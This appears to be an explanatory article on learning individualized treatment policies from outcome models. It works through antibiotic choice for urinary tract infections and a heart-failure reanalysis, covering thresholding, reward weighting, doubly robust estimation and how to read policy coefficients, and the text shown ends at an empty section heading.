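# Interpretability and performance when clinical treatment policies are learned from outcome models

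## How is a treatment policy learned from outcome models?

A treatment policy is a rule that takes a patient's recorded features, such as age, test results and past prescriptions, and returns one recommended treatment. Statisticians call it an individualized treatment rule. A policy can be a line in a hospital guideline ("nitrofurantoin, unless the last infection resisted it") or a program that reads hundreds of fields from a medical record and names a drug. Doctors want such rules because patients with the same diagnosis can respond very differently to the same drug. *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Qian and Murphy, 2011) gives the example of the antipsychotic olanzapine, which some patients with schizophrenia have to stop taking because of serious side effects or worsening symptoms, while others improve on it with little trouble.

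A common way to learn a policy from past records is to fit one model per treatment option, each predicting how a patient would do under that option, and then recommend the option with the best prediction. The form of the policy therefore depends on the form of the models. If the models are simple, a clinician can read the resulting rule, but it may choose treatments badly. Flexible models may choose well, but they produce a rule that nobody can read. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) described this trade-off in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, which studied the choice of an antibiotic for a urinary tract infection.

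### Four antibiotics and a late laboratory report

A woman comes to a clinic with a urinary tract infection. A laboratory can grow the bacteria from a specimen and test them against a panel of antibiotics, but the results take several days and she needs a drug now. Four drugs are in common use. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are first-line antibiotics, which doctors prefer to try first. They are narrow-spectrum, meaning that they act on fewer kinds of bacteria. Ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are second-line, broad-spectrum drugs. They work more often for the individual patient, but they carry a higher risk of side effects, and heavy use increases resistance across the population. The doctor must therefore balance avoiding inappropriate therapy, which means giving a drug to which the infection is resistant, against keeping second-line use low.

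Boominathan and colleagues drew on the records of two Boston hospitals, with 15,806 specimens from 13,682 women between 2007 and 2016. The features include age, race, earlier infections, earlier antibiotics, other illnesses and the share of recent specimens at the same location that resisted each drug. The cohort covers only uncomplicated infections treated with exactly one of the four antibiotics. In the years 2007 to 2013, which served for fitting the models, resistance and prescribing looked like this:

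| Antibiotic | Line | Specimens resistant | Share of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | first | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | first | 19.6% | 41.5% |
| Ciprofloxacin | second | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| Levofloxacin | second | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Doctors' most frequent choice was also the drug that failed most often in the laboratory, which suggests some room for a better rule.

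This example is unusual because the laboratory tests every specimen in the cohort against all four drugs, including the three that the patient never took, so the outcomes are fully observed. Researchers can therefore evaluate a proposed policy by checking whether the drug it recommends for each patient would have worked. The test shows what happens to the bacteria in the laboratory, which is a good stand-in for a cure but not the same thing. Cancer researchers can do something similar by implanting a patient's tumour tissue in mice and trying several treatments on it, though this takes two to eight months. In most of medicine, the record shows only the outcome of the drug the patient took, and what the other drugs would have done stays unknown.

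### Value, regret and outcome models

Write X for a patient's features, a for a treatment option and Y for the outcome, scored so that larger is better; for an antibiotic, Y is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it does not. Let Q(x, a) be the average outcome among patients with features x if they all receive a. A policy d assigns the treatment d(x) to a patient with features x. Its value is the average outcome if every patient were treated as d recommends:

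V(d) = E[Q(X, d(X))]

The E stands for an average over the patient population. The simplest policy is a constant one, which gives every patient the same treatment. If every woman in the 2007 to 2013 data had received nitrofurantoin, the drug would have matched the infection in 88.8% of specimens, so the value of that policy on those data is 0.888.

Each patient's treatment affects only that patient's term in the average, so the best policy gives each patient the option with the highest Q(x, a). A policy's regret is the value of the best possible policy minus its own value. If the best possible policy would succeed in 93 patients out of 100 and another would succeed in 90, the second has a regret of 0.03.

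Nobody knows the true Q. An outcome model is an estimate of it for one treatment option, fitted to past patients, and the usual notation is f_a(x). Putting the estimates where the truth should be gives the policy

d(x) = argmax over a of f_a(x)

where "argmax" means the option at which the quantity is largest. This is the indirect approach. It goes by several names. In statistics it is the one-decision case of Q-learning, a method for planning a sequence of treatments. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe how Q-learning starts from the last decision and works backwards, fitting a model at each stage; with a single decision only the first of those fits remains, followed by the argmax. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), who build policies in the form of decision trees, call the same recipe "regress-and-compare". The alternative, the direct approach,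 searches among policies themselves for one with a high estimated value.

The model class is the set of functions that a fitting procedure may choose from, such as all linear functions of the features or all decision trees with two levels of questions. The policy class is the set of policies that a learning procedure can return. An analyst may restrict the policy class for non-statistical reasons. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) mentions budgets, fairness rules that forbid the use of some features, and the need for a rule that emergency medical staff can apply in the field, such as a small decision tree.

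Their definition of regret differs from the one above. Athey and Wager compare a learned policy with the best policy in the chosen class, while the definition above compares it with the best policy of any form. A procedure can therefore have almost no regret by their definition and still perform much worse than a policy outside the class. The difference in performance between the best policy overall and the best policy in the class is the performance lost by requiring a simple form, so assessing that loss requires the broader definition.

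### When the record shows only one outcome

When outcomes are fully observed, an analyst fits the nitrofurantoin model on every patient, since every specimen has a nitrofurantoin result. Otherwise, the analyst can fit it only on patients who took the drug, and doctors did not choose those patients at random. Sicker patients tend to get more aggressive treatment, so a naive comparison can make a strong drug look harmful merely because it went to people who were already doing badly.

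Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, called no unmeasured confounding, is that among patients with the same recorded features, the treatment each received was unrelated to how they would have responded. It fails if, for example, a doctor prescribes a broad-spectrum drug because a patient looks very ill but doesn't record that impression. Researchers cannot rule this out from the records alone. The second assumption, called positivity or overlap, is that every option had some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient. If doctors never give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to people with a recorded sulfonamide allergy, the data contain nothing about how it would work for them, and any prediction a model makes for them is an extrapolation.

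Wang and Tom list two further conditions. The recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded treatment produces, and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. Over the years, antibiotic use does not fully meet the second condition, because each broad-spectrum prescription adds a little to the resistance that later patients face. An explicit penalty for second-line use is one way to account for that harm when choosing a treatment.

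Researchers have tried to rely on weaker assumptions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops estimates for cases where the assumption of no unobserved confounding fails. But the basic approach is still in use. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) makes the standard overlap assumption and searches within a fixed policy class.

Given the two assumptions, there is a way to estimate the value of a policy without modelling outcomes at all. Take the patients whose actual treatment happens to agree with the policy, and weight each by one over the probability of having received that treatment. This is inverse-probability weighting. With n patients, A_i for the treatment that patient i received and p_a(x) for the probability that a patient with features x receives a, the estimate is

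(1/n) × the sum, over patients with A_i = d(X_i), of Y_i / p_{A_i}(X_i)

Suppose doctors gave a certain kind of patient nitrofurantoin one time in five. If the policy recommends it for all such patients, only a fifth of them got the treatment it recommends, and each of those counts five times to stand in for the rest. Among patients with the same features, this weight cancels the probability of getting the recommended treatment, which leaves Q(x, d(x)), and averaging over all patients gives the value formula above. Investigators set the treatment probabilities in a randomized trial, but an analyst using hospital records has to estimate them, and errors in those estimates carry over into the estimated value. Rarely chosen treatments also cause problems, since a patient who had a 1% chance of getting her treatment counts a hundred times, and a handful of such patients can dominate the result.

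The doubly robust score combines the weights with an outcome model. For patient i and option a it is

Γ_i(a) = f_a(X_i) + 1{A_i = a} × (Y_i − f_a(X_i)) / p_a(X_i)

where 1{A_i = a} equals 1 if the patient received a and 0 otherwise. Amram and colleagues break the calculation into three steps: estimate the probability of each treatment for each patient, estimate each patient's outcome under each treatment, then combine the two. For a drug the patient did not take, the score is simply the model's prediction. For the drug she took, it is the prediction plus a correction, the model's error on her case, magnified by the inverse probability.

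An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a drug truly works in 60% of 100 similar patients, but a bad outcome model predicts 80%. Doctors gave the drug to 40 of the 100, and it worked in 24. Each of those 24 gets a score of 0.8 + 0.2/0.4 = 1.3. The 16 in whom it failed each get 0.8 − 0.8/0.4 = −1.2, and the 60 who took something else keep 0.8. The scores add up to 60, so their average is 0.60, the drug's true success rate. Some scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but this is harmless because only averages matter. The estimate goes wrong only when both the outcome model and the treatment probabilities are wrong. If only the probabilities are wrong, the model's errors still average zero among the treated, and dividing them by a wrong probability leaves that average at zero.

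Doubly robust scores also improve precision. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, consider a case in which the errors of both the probabilities and the outcome models shrink slowly, in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of patients. The bound on regret within the policy class shrinks at the same rate with weighting alone, so halving it takes sixteen times as many patients, compared with four times as many with doubly robust scores. To guard against overfitting, Zhou and colleagues also split the patients into groups and compute each patient's score from models fitted on the other groups.

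These scores can replace the laboratory results. Boominathan and colleagues note that their methods would apply to ordinary records if an analyst first estimated the missing outcomes. The antibiotic data let them study the choice of policy separately from the harder problem of estimating the outcomes of treatments patients did not receive.

### From four predictions to one drug

The plain argmax rule would be a poor antibiotic policy because it would prescribe second-line drugs to almost everybody. The second-line drugs, levofloxacin and ciprofloxacin, fail so much less often that one of them nearly always has the highest prediction. Let C(a) be 1 if option a is a second-line drug and 0 if it is a first-line drug. Boominathan and colleagues describe two ways to use C(a) to limit second-line prescribing.

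Thresholding gives each drug a threshold t_a and counts the drug as effective for a patient if the prediction f_a(x) is at least t_a. The rule then chooses the cheapest drug that counts as effective. If none does, it chooses nitrofurantoin, the first-line drug with the lower resistance rate. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried 1,331 combinations and, for each of several caps on second-line use, kept the one that worked best on patients held back from the fitting. A doctor might describe the choice of drug in similar terms. In the same group's clinical paper, *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*, Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues describe their algorithm as recommending the narrowest antibiotic that should work. Kanjilal told MIT News that one can ask doctors what probability of treatment failure they would accept in exchange for a given cut in second-line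 use.

Hospitals have used simple rules of this kind. The review *Use of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Improved Diagnosis of Urinary Tract Infections* describes a randomized trial by Gohil and colleagues in which the ordering software recommended standard-spectrum drugs for patients at low estimated risk of a resistant infection. Days of extended-spectrum treatment fell by 17.4% compared with routine efforts to limit antibiotic use.

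Expected reward maximization puts both aims on one scale. A weight w between 0 and 1 says how much effectiveness matters, and the policy is

d(x) = argmax over a of w × f_a(x) + (1 − w) × (1 − C(a))

The policy chooses a second-line drug over a first-line drug only if the second-line drug's predicted probability of working is higher by more than (1 − w)/w. At w = 1, any lead is enough; at w = 0.88, the lead must exceed 13.6 percentage points, and at w = 0.85, 17.6 points. So w determines how much more likely to work a broad-spectrum drug must be to justify prescribing it. Each value of w gives a different policy, and the idea is to let clinicians choose from the whole range.

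Here is one patient under both rules. The probabilities and the thresholds are invented.

| Antibiotic | Predicted to work | Threshold | Counts as effective? | Reward at w = 0.88 | Reward at w = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | 0.81 | 0.80 | yes | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 0.70 | 0.80 | no | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0.96 | 0.90 | yes | 0.845 | 0.816 |
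| Levofloxacin | 0.95 | 0.90 | yes | 0.836 | 0.808 |

Thresholding recommends nitrofurantoin because it meets its threshold and carries no penalty. Maximizing expected reward with w = 0.88 leads to ciprofloxacin, because its 15-point lead over nitrofurantoin in predicted probability of effectiveness exceeds its 13.6-point penalty. At w = 0.85, the penalty exceeds 15 points, so the recommendation changes back to nitrofurantoin.

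If the prediction for nitrofurantoin slips from 0.81 to 0.79, thresholding switches the patient to a second-line drug, although hardly anything about her has changed. For a patient with predictions of 0.60, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.85, no drug clears its threshold, so the fallback gives her nitrofurantoin with a predicted 60% chance of success. Maximizing expected reward at w = 0.88 would give her a second-line drug instead. Boominathan and colleagues point out that reducing each prediction to a yes or no discards information, since two drugs of equal cost can both clear their thresholds even when the model is far more confident in one of them. They grant that thresholding may be easier for a lay audience to follow than maximizing a reward.

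Later work adds more factors to the reward. In *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) compute a value for each of 13 antibiotics and choose the drug with the highest value. The value includes the predicted risks of toxicity and of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotics, and features of the drug such as whether it comes as a tablet. The weights come from an exercise in which 49 clinicians ranked fictional antibiotics, so nobody has to pick a w by hand. For severely ill patients, the algorithm gives more weight to the chance that the drug will work.

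### The outcome models fix the policy class

Suppose each outcome model is linear, f_a(x) = θ_a · x, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. The argmax rule then prefers drug a to drug b when (θ_a − θ_b) · x is positive. This expression is also linear, so the rule can only divide patients with straight boundaries. For example, no pair of models linear in age could produce the rule "drug A for the youngest and the oldest patients, drug B for those in between", even if it were the right one, because two straight lines cross at most once. Qian and Murphy make the general point that choosing a class of outcome models implicitly chooses a policy class, which contains every rule obtained by taking the argmax of some member of the model class.

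A policy derived from outcome models need not have the same form as the models. Comparing four decision trees, each with two levels of questions and so four end points, can divide patients into as many as 256 groups (4^4), whereas a single tree divides them into four. Logistic regression, which Boominathan and colleagues used for their predictions, converts a linear score into a probability through an S-shaped curve. Because the curve always rises, two first-line drugs can be compared by their linear scores alone. Under expected reward, the choice between a first-line and a second-line drug depends on whether the difference between two probabilities exceeds a fixed penalty, which makes the boundary between the two choices curved.

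A policy can be linear even when the outcomes are not, provided that the nonlinear part is the same for every treatment option. The choice between two options depends on the treatment contrast, the difference between a patient's expected outcomes under them. The prognostic part, which raises or lowers the expected outcome equally under every option, cancels out of this difference. For example, if a long history of infections made all four drugs ten percentage points less likely to work, every prediction would change but the recommendations would not. Boominathan and colleagues write that a linear policy requires linear outcome models. This is slightly too strong mathematically, but it is a fair description of the usual practice, because analysts fit a separate model for each drug and nothing in that procedure makes the nonlinear parts of four flexible models cancel.

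"Interpretable" is a loose word. Under a demanding but practical definition, a treatment policy is interpretable if a person can state in general what it does, trace how it reached a particular recommendation, and spot an error in it. Amram and colleagues stress the last of these, arguing that people should be able to find and correct flaws in a model. They think this matters more for a policy than for a prediction, because a policy recommends actions with direct consequences.

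The recommendation for the invented patient above passes part of this test, because anyone can check that 0.81 is more than 0.80 and that nitrofurantoin is a first-line drug. But those checks cover only the last step. The 0.81 came from the outcome model, so a doctor who suspects that it doesn't reflect last month's resistant infection has to examine that model. If the model is linear, she can check whether the coefficient for earlier resistance has the sign she expects. A model that combines several hundred trees has no such coefficient, even though the last step would be just as easy to follow.

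## What can a clinician read from the coefficients of a linear policy?

A coefficient in one drug's model is little help in choosing between drugs until a doctor compares it with the coefficient for the same feature in another drug's model. A linear policy gives each option a the score θ_a · x, where x contains the patient's features and usually a constant 1, which gives each option a starting score. The policy recommends the option with the highest score, so only the differences between weights, θ_a − θ_b, affect the choice between options a and b. Adding 5 to the weight on age for every drug would raise all of a 40-year-old's scores by 200 but would not change any recommendation.

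*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines linear policies in this way and describes the weights as measuring a feature's importance for a specific treatment. This usual description can mislead, because a feature may have a large weight for every treatment and still not affect which one the policy picks.

With K options there are K(K−1)/2 pairs to compare, which means one pair for two drugs, six for the four drugs in the urinary infection data, and 78 for the 13 antibiotics that Howard, Green and colleagues considered. Three lists of coefficient differences, each comparing nitrofurantoin with one other drug, are enough to describe a four-drug policy fully, since any other difference follows by subtraction. To explain a single recommendation, a doctor needs only the three comparisons that involve the recommended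 drug.

### An example by hand

Here are two invented linear models for the two first-line drugs, with three features.

| | Nitrofurantoin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Earlier infection resisted nitrofurantoin (yes = 1) | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Earlier infection resisted trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (yes = 1) | −0.1 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
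| Infections in the past year (number) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Suppose a woman had three infections in the past year, one of which resisted nitrofurantoin and none of which resisted trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Her score is 2.0 − 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.1 for nitrofurantoin and 1.5 − 0.2 − 1.2 = 0.1 for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so the policy recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The last column gives the difference between the scores directly, 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the negative sign means the same recommendation. If an earlier infection had also resisted trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the difference would be +1.0 and the policy would recommend nitrofurantoin.

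Going through the four combinations of the two resistance features shows that the policy recommends nitrofurantoin unless an earlier infection resisted it and none resisted the alternative. The number of infections does not affect the choice, because it lowered both of her scores by 1.2. That was more than anything else in her record, so a doctor who read only the nitrofurantoin model would have taken it for the main consideration. *Sequential Advantage Selection for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2014), which presents a method for finding the few features that a treatment decision needs, accordingly counts a feature as important only if its weight in the treatment contrast is not zero.

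### What favours nitrofurantoin in the Boston data

Boominathan and colleagues made this comparison for the two first-line drugs. They chose the pair because many patients have an infection that resists exactly one of the two, so choosing correctly between them matters a great deal. For a policy with w = 0.88, these are the features with large differences in favour of nitrofurantoin:

| Feature | Look-back window |
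|---|---|
| Resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 180 days |
| Resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | any time |
| Resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 90 days |
| Treatment with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 7 days |
| Treatment with a folate inhibitor | 7 days |
| Specimen taken in the emergency room | none |
| Treatment with clarithromycin | 14 days |
| Resistance to gentamicin | any time |
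| Resistance to ciprofloxacin | 180 days |
| Treatment with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 14 days |

The weights behind this table belong to a linear policy. The researchers trained it directly, by searching for scores that lead to good choices, rather than deriving it from outcome models.

Much of the list makes clinical sense. Bacteria that resisted a drug before will probably resist it again, and recent treatment with a drug favours resistant strains. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a folate inhibitor, so the entry for that class largely repeats the one above it. Apart from the emergency room, every feature concerns the patient's own history. Boominathan and colleagues found that local resistance rates and hospital-wide antibiotic use helped less in choosing between the first-line drugs. Clarithromycin is harder to explain, since doctors mostly prescribe it for chest and throat infections.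 A doctor could reasonably ask how many women in the data had taken it in the previous two weeks.

The three entries for earlier resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole need care because their time windows overlap. *Data Description*, the documentation for the released version of the hospitals' data, defines indicators for resistance in the preceding 14, 30, 90 and 180 days and at any time, excluding the last seven days so that the current infection cannot affect the features. A resistant result from 60 days ago therefore switches on the 90-day, 180-day and any-time indicators, and the doctor has to add their weights. If the differences were 0.3 for 90 days, 0.5 for 180 days and 0.4 for any time, a result from 60 days ago would count for 1.2 in favour of nitrofurantoin, one from 120 days ago for 0.9, and one from two years ago for 0.4. The 0.3 is only the extra amount for a result between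 30 and 90 days old compared with one between 90 and 180 days old. For a result from 20 days ago, she would also need the weight of the 30-day indicator, which is not among the ten.

The indicators for past prescriptions overlap even more. The data have separate columns for the drug, its subclass and its class, each with six time windows, so a single prescription from last week can set as many as 18 indicators to 1.

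The meaning of a coefficient also depends on what a zero stands for. A zero for resistance in the past 90 days can mean that the laboratory tested an infection and found the drug effective, or that it tested nothing. The weight therefore compares women who had a resistant result with a group that includes both women whose results showed no resistance and women who had no results. The local resistance rate defaults to zero when a clinic has no earlier specimens, so that clinic looks the same as one with no resistance. A variable's name can also misstate the period it covers. The cohort excludes women who had surgery in the past 90 days, so the 180-day surgery indicator covers only days 91 to 180.

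### When the drugs differ in cost

Boominathan and colleagues write that linear outcome models let a reader interpret the policy through differences in coefficients, comparing drugs in pairs when there are more than two. This is true of linear scores, but their outcome models were logistic regressions, which are linear in the log-odds that a drug works (the logarithm of the chance that it works divided by the chance that it fails). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, and log-odds of 2 to 0.88. Because probability is not linear in log-odds, coefficient differences in logistic models fully describe the choice only between drugs of equal cost.

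Expected reward maximization selects a second-line drug only if its lead in probability exceeds a fixed penalty, which is 0.136 at w = 0.88. Subtracting coefficients gives the lead in log-odds instead. The table shows three patients for whom the second-line drug has the same log-odds lead of 0.8.

| Log-odds for the first-line drug | Chance that it works | Chance that the second-line drug works | Lead | Choice at w = 0.88 |
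|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.190 | second-line |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.142 | second-line |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.062 | first-line |

The coefficient differences are the same in all three rows, but the choices differ. A log-odds lead of 0.8 is enough to choose the second-line drug only if the first-line drug has between about a 16% and a 71% chance of working, and a lead below about 0.55 is never enough. A lead of 0.8 is realistic, since nitrofurantoin would have worked in 88.8% of specimens in the 2007 to 2013 data and ciprofloxacin in 94.7%, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. The average patient is therefore close to the bottom row.

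The prognostic part, which cancels between drugs of equal cost, now affects the decision. Suppose each infection in the past year lowers the log-odds by 0.4 for both drugs, as in the example worked by hand. A woman with no recent infections and log-odds of 2 for the first-line drug gets that drug. With three infections, her log-odds fall to 0.8 and she gets the second-line drug, even though the difference between the two coefficients for this feature is zero. This is sensible, because a broader drug can improve little on one that will very probably work. But a doctor who had dismissed the number of infections as irrelevant because its coefficients cancel could not explain the switch.

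*Making accurate and interpretable treatment decisions for binary outcomes* (2023) arrives at a rule of the same form. It assigns losses to the possible outcomes and writes the best treatment rule as an inequality between those losses and the estimated treatment effect.

Two kinds of policy avoid this problem. If the outcome models predict probabilities with a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, the penalty only shifts the starting score. In the directly trained policy of Boominathan and colleagues, the training rewards already include the penalty, so differences between the policy's weights describe the choice between any two of the four drugs. However, that policy needs a separate set of weights for every value of w, whereas in the indirect approach a hospital that changes its view of second-line drugs can adjust w and keep the same four models.

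Under thresholding, a drug counts as effective if its prediction reaches the threshold set for that drug. For a logistic model with a threshold of 0.80, this means log-odds of at least 1.39. A doctor should therefore read each drug's coefficients separately, without subtracting those of another drug.

### How much a weight is worth

The coefficients of an outcome model are in the units of the outcome. If we read the scores in the worked example as log-odds, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole has an 82% chance of working for a woman with no recent infections and no earlier resistance. If an earlier infection resisted the drug, the coefficient of −1.3 lowers that chance to 55%. A specialist can compare these figures with her own experience or the laboratory's records and object if they look wrong.

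The weights of a directly learned policy offer no such check. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, learn a linear rule for two treatments and warn that its score has no direct connection to a probability. Multiplying every weight by ten changes none of the recommendations, so the value of the policy stays the same. The functions optimized in practice do fix a scale, but it comes from the fitting method and has no clinical meaning. A doctor can see from the weights that earlier resistance counts three times as much as the emergency room, but she cannot tell from a small lead in the score whether the two drugs would do almost equally well for her patient.

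Even the relative sizes of weights depend on the units of the features. A weight of 0.02 per year of age separates a 25-year-old from a 65-year-old by 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 difference made by a yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.5. Analysts often standardize, dividing each feature by its standard deviation so that a weight refers to a typical amount of variation. This helps with age but can make a rare feature look unimportant. If 1% of patients have a condition, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a standardized weight of 0.1 means that having the condition shifts a patient's score by 1.0. The condition ranks low by standardized weight because it seldom changes anybody's treatment, though it may determine treatment for the few patients who have it.

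Zhang and colleagues used standardized weights to rank features in a study of 2,190 people with migraine, comparing the drug galcanezumab with other, mostly older, preventive treatments. Acid reflux ranked first, followed by age and nausea. The ranking is easy to read, but the estimates behind it are noisy. A policy using acid reflux alone had an estimated value of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.12 to 2.42, compared with 0.47 for giving everybody galcanezumab. The number of features that seemed to matter also depended on how the penalty was chosen. Under one standard method, 22 features had weights above 1% of the largest, and under another, 14 did.

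One benefit of readable weights is that anyone who reads the list can question whether a variable should be there. Zhang and colleagues removed ethnicity from the policy for ethical reasons, but an indicator for Black patients ranks fifth.

### Correlated features and separate penalties

A weight describes what happens when one feature changes and all the others stay the same. Zhang and colleagues read a positive weight more loosely, to mean that patients with larger values of the feature receive the treatment more often. This reading can fail when features are correlated, because patients with a high value of one feature may also tend to have a high value of another whose weight is negative and larger in magnitude, and so receive the treatment less often. *Sequential Advantage Selection* reports a related difficulty in its simulations, where correlation between features made it hard to judge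 from the size of a weight how strongly that feature influenced the choice of treatment.

Correlation also makes the weights unstable. Suppose two indicators are nearly always on together and their weights should sum to 1.0. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights, tends to give each about 0.5. The lasso, which penalizes their absolute sizes and can set weights to exactly zero, may give 1.0 to one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample of patients could change which one it drops. The recommendations would hardly change, but a doctor who concluded that the dropped feature was irrelevant would be wrong. Resistance to ciprofloxacin and resistance to levofloxacin occur together so often that Boominathan and colleagues gave the two drugs matched thresholds, and the features for past resistance to them probably have the same problem.

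Fitting the outcome models separately creates a subtler problem. Penalties shrink coefficients toward zero to prevent overfitting, and the amount of shrinkage may differ between two models. In the simplest case, with standardized and uncorrelated features, the lasso moves every coefficient in a model toward zero by a fixed amount. Suppose a feature's true coefficient is −0.6 for both drugs, so the feature has no bearing on the choice. If the penalty moves one estimate by 0.1 and the other by 0.4, the fitted coefficients are −0.5 and −0.2, and a clinician could mistake their difference of −0.3 for a reason to prefer one drug.

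Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe this failure for two separate lassos and note that it can occur even when the treatment has no effect on anyone. It is worst when the treatment groups differ in size. In ordinary records, an analyst can fit each model only on the patients who took that drug, so a levofloxacin model for these women would have less than a tenth as many patients as a trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole model. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) gives the same warning about fitting one risk model per treatment, particularly where the true effect is close to zero. Complete laboratory results remove the difference in sample size but not the whole problem, because resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is nearly four times as common as resistance to levofloxacin,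 so the two models are fitted to very different numbers of failures.

One remedy that Nie and Wager describe is to fit a single lasso to both groups, with one set of weights for the prognostic part and another for the contrast:

predicted outcome = b · x + (W − 0.5) × (δ · x)

where W is 1 for patients who received the treatment and 0 for the rest. The treatment contrast is then δ · x. Because the penalty acts on δ itself, a feature with no bearing on the choice tends to get a weight of exactly zero.

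This also helps keep the explanation short. The difference between two sparse models (models with few nonzero coefficients) may not be sparse. If the nitrofurantoin model uses 10 features and the trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole model uses 10 others, comparing them involves 20 features, and a four-drug policy could involve 40. Short rules are possible when researchers aim for them. In *Learning Treatment Policies for Empiric Antibiotic Prescription*, Boominathan derived a policy for these infections that uses fewer than 20 features.

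Finally, the weights are not causal effects of the features. Under the assumptions needed to learn from records, the treatment contrast estimates the causal effect of changing a patient's drug, but not of changing the patient's features. The weight on the emergency room does not mean that moving a woman to an outpatient clinic would change which drugs her bacteria resist. Women who go to the emergency room probably differ from the others in ways that the record only partly captures, and the location stands in for those differences. The weight on clarithromycin may have a similar origin, so it does not show that avoiding clarithromycin would keep trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole effective.

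### Dozens of coefficients in a heart-failure model

Unlike those in the hand-worked example, coefficients learned from real records often do not reduce to one sentence, as a recent study of heart failure shows. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (Santana, Katayama and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four randomized trials in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, a form of the disease in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood at each beat. The largest, TOPCAT, compared spironolactone with placebo, and the analysis used 1,536 of its patients. The outcome was the change in a quality-of-life score.

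The researchers fitted the model in two stages. A lasso first predicted the outcome from the patient's features and the average effect of treatment, which captured most of the prognostic part. A ridge regression then modelled what was left over, using the treatment indicator and its product with each feature. The estimated contrast for a patient is

β_T + β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 + …

where β_T is the overall effect of treatment and each further coefficient tells how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the benefit. There is nothing to subtract here, because the model describes the contrast itself. The separate stages also keep strong prognostic features from crowding out the weaker signals about who benefits.

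For spironolactone, the largest coefficients on standardized features were +0.110 for a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min, −0.108 for diabetes, −0.100 for taking oral diabetes drugs and −0.084 for blood urea nitrogen. Both negative diabetes coefficients apply to a patient who takes tablets for diabetes, much as one old laboratory result counts in several windows in the antibiotic data.

The kidney coefficients are more puzzling. Low creatinine clearance and high blood urea nitrogen are both signs of poor kidney function, yet the first counts in favour of spironolactone and the second against it. Santana and colleagues suggest that patients with low clearance may benefit because the hormone that spironolactone blocks plays a larger part in their disease. This may be true, but correlated features could produce the same pattern. The researchers dropped one feature from each pair with a correlation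 above 0.6, but several related measures of kidney function could still split a single signal between them. To see how kidney failure affects the policy's recommendation for a patient, a doctor needs to add up all the kidney terms, because the sum may have a different sign from any one coefficient.

The researchers had doubts about enrolment at sites in Russia and Georgia, so they also ran the analysis on only the 719 patients from the Americas. The main coefficients were fairly stable, and the leading features were still diabetes, low creatinine clearance and bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. This is weaker support than a new trial would give, because the original analysis included those 719 patients.

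In the half of patients with higher predicted benefits, quality of life improved by 2.4 points more on spironolactone than on placebo. In the other half, it improved by 4.8 points less. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffled the treatments at random, gave a p-value of 0.001 for this 7.2-point gap. But the test kept each patient in the same group throughout, so it did not account for overfitting if the groups came from a model fitted to the same patients. There was also no second spironolactone trial on which to test the coefficients.

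Santana and colleagues write that a linear combination of "dozens of coefficients" is difficult to turn into clinical decision rules, so they trained a three-level decision tree to imitate the model's predictions. The tree uses clinical units instead of standardized ones. For spironolactone, the first split is on diabetes. The tree predicts the most benefit for patients who have no diabetes, have bundle branch block and take no statins. It predicts the most harm for patients with diabetes who take oral diabetes drugs and have a creatinine clearance of 71.9 mL/min or less. In that branch, worse kidney function goes with more predicted harm. A doctor would be unlikely to guess this from the coefficient of +0.110 at the top of the list.

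A short tree also makes mistakes easier to notice. The study's main text lists swelling from fluid as the first question in the tree for sildenafil, one of the other drugs, but the figure caption lists diabetes. A reader who compares the two can spot the discrepancy, but could easily miss a wrong entry among dozens of ridge coefficients.

The trees only approximate the ridge models, reproducing between 54% and 67% of the variation in their predictions across the four trials. For spironolactone, the tree and the ridge model agreed for 78.8% of patients on whether the predicted benefit was high or low. A doctor following the tree would therefore reach a different conclusion from the ridge model for about one patient in five, and could not tell from the tree which patients those are.

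## Why can simple outcome models pick the wrong treatment?

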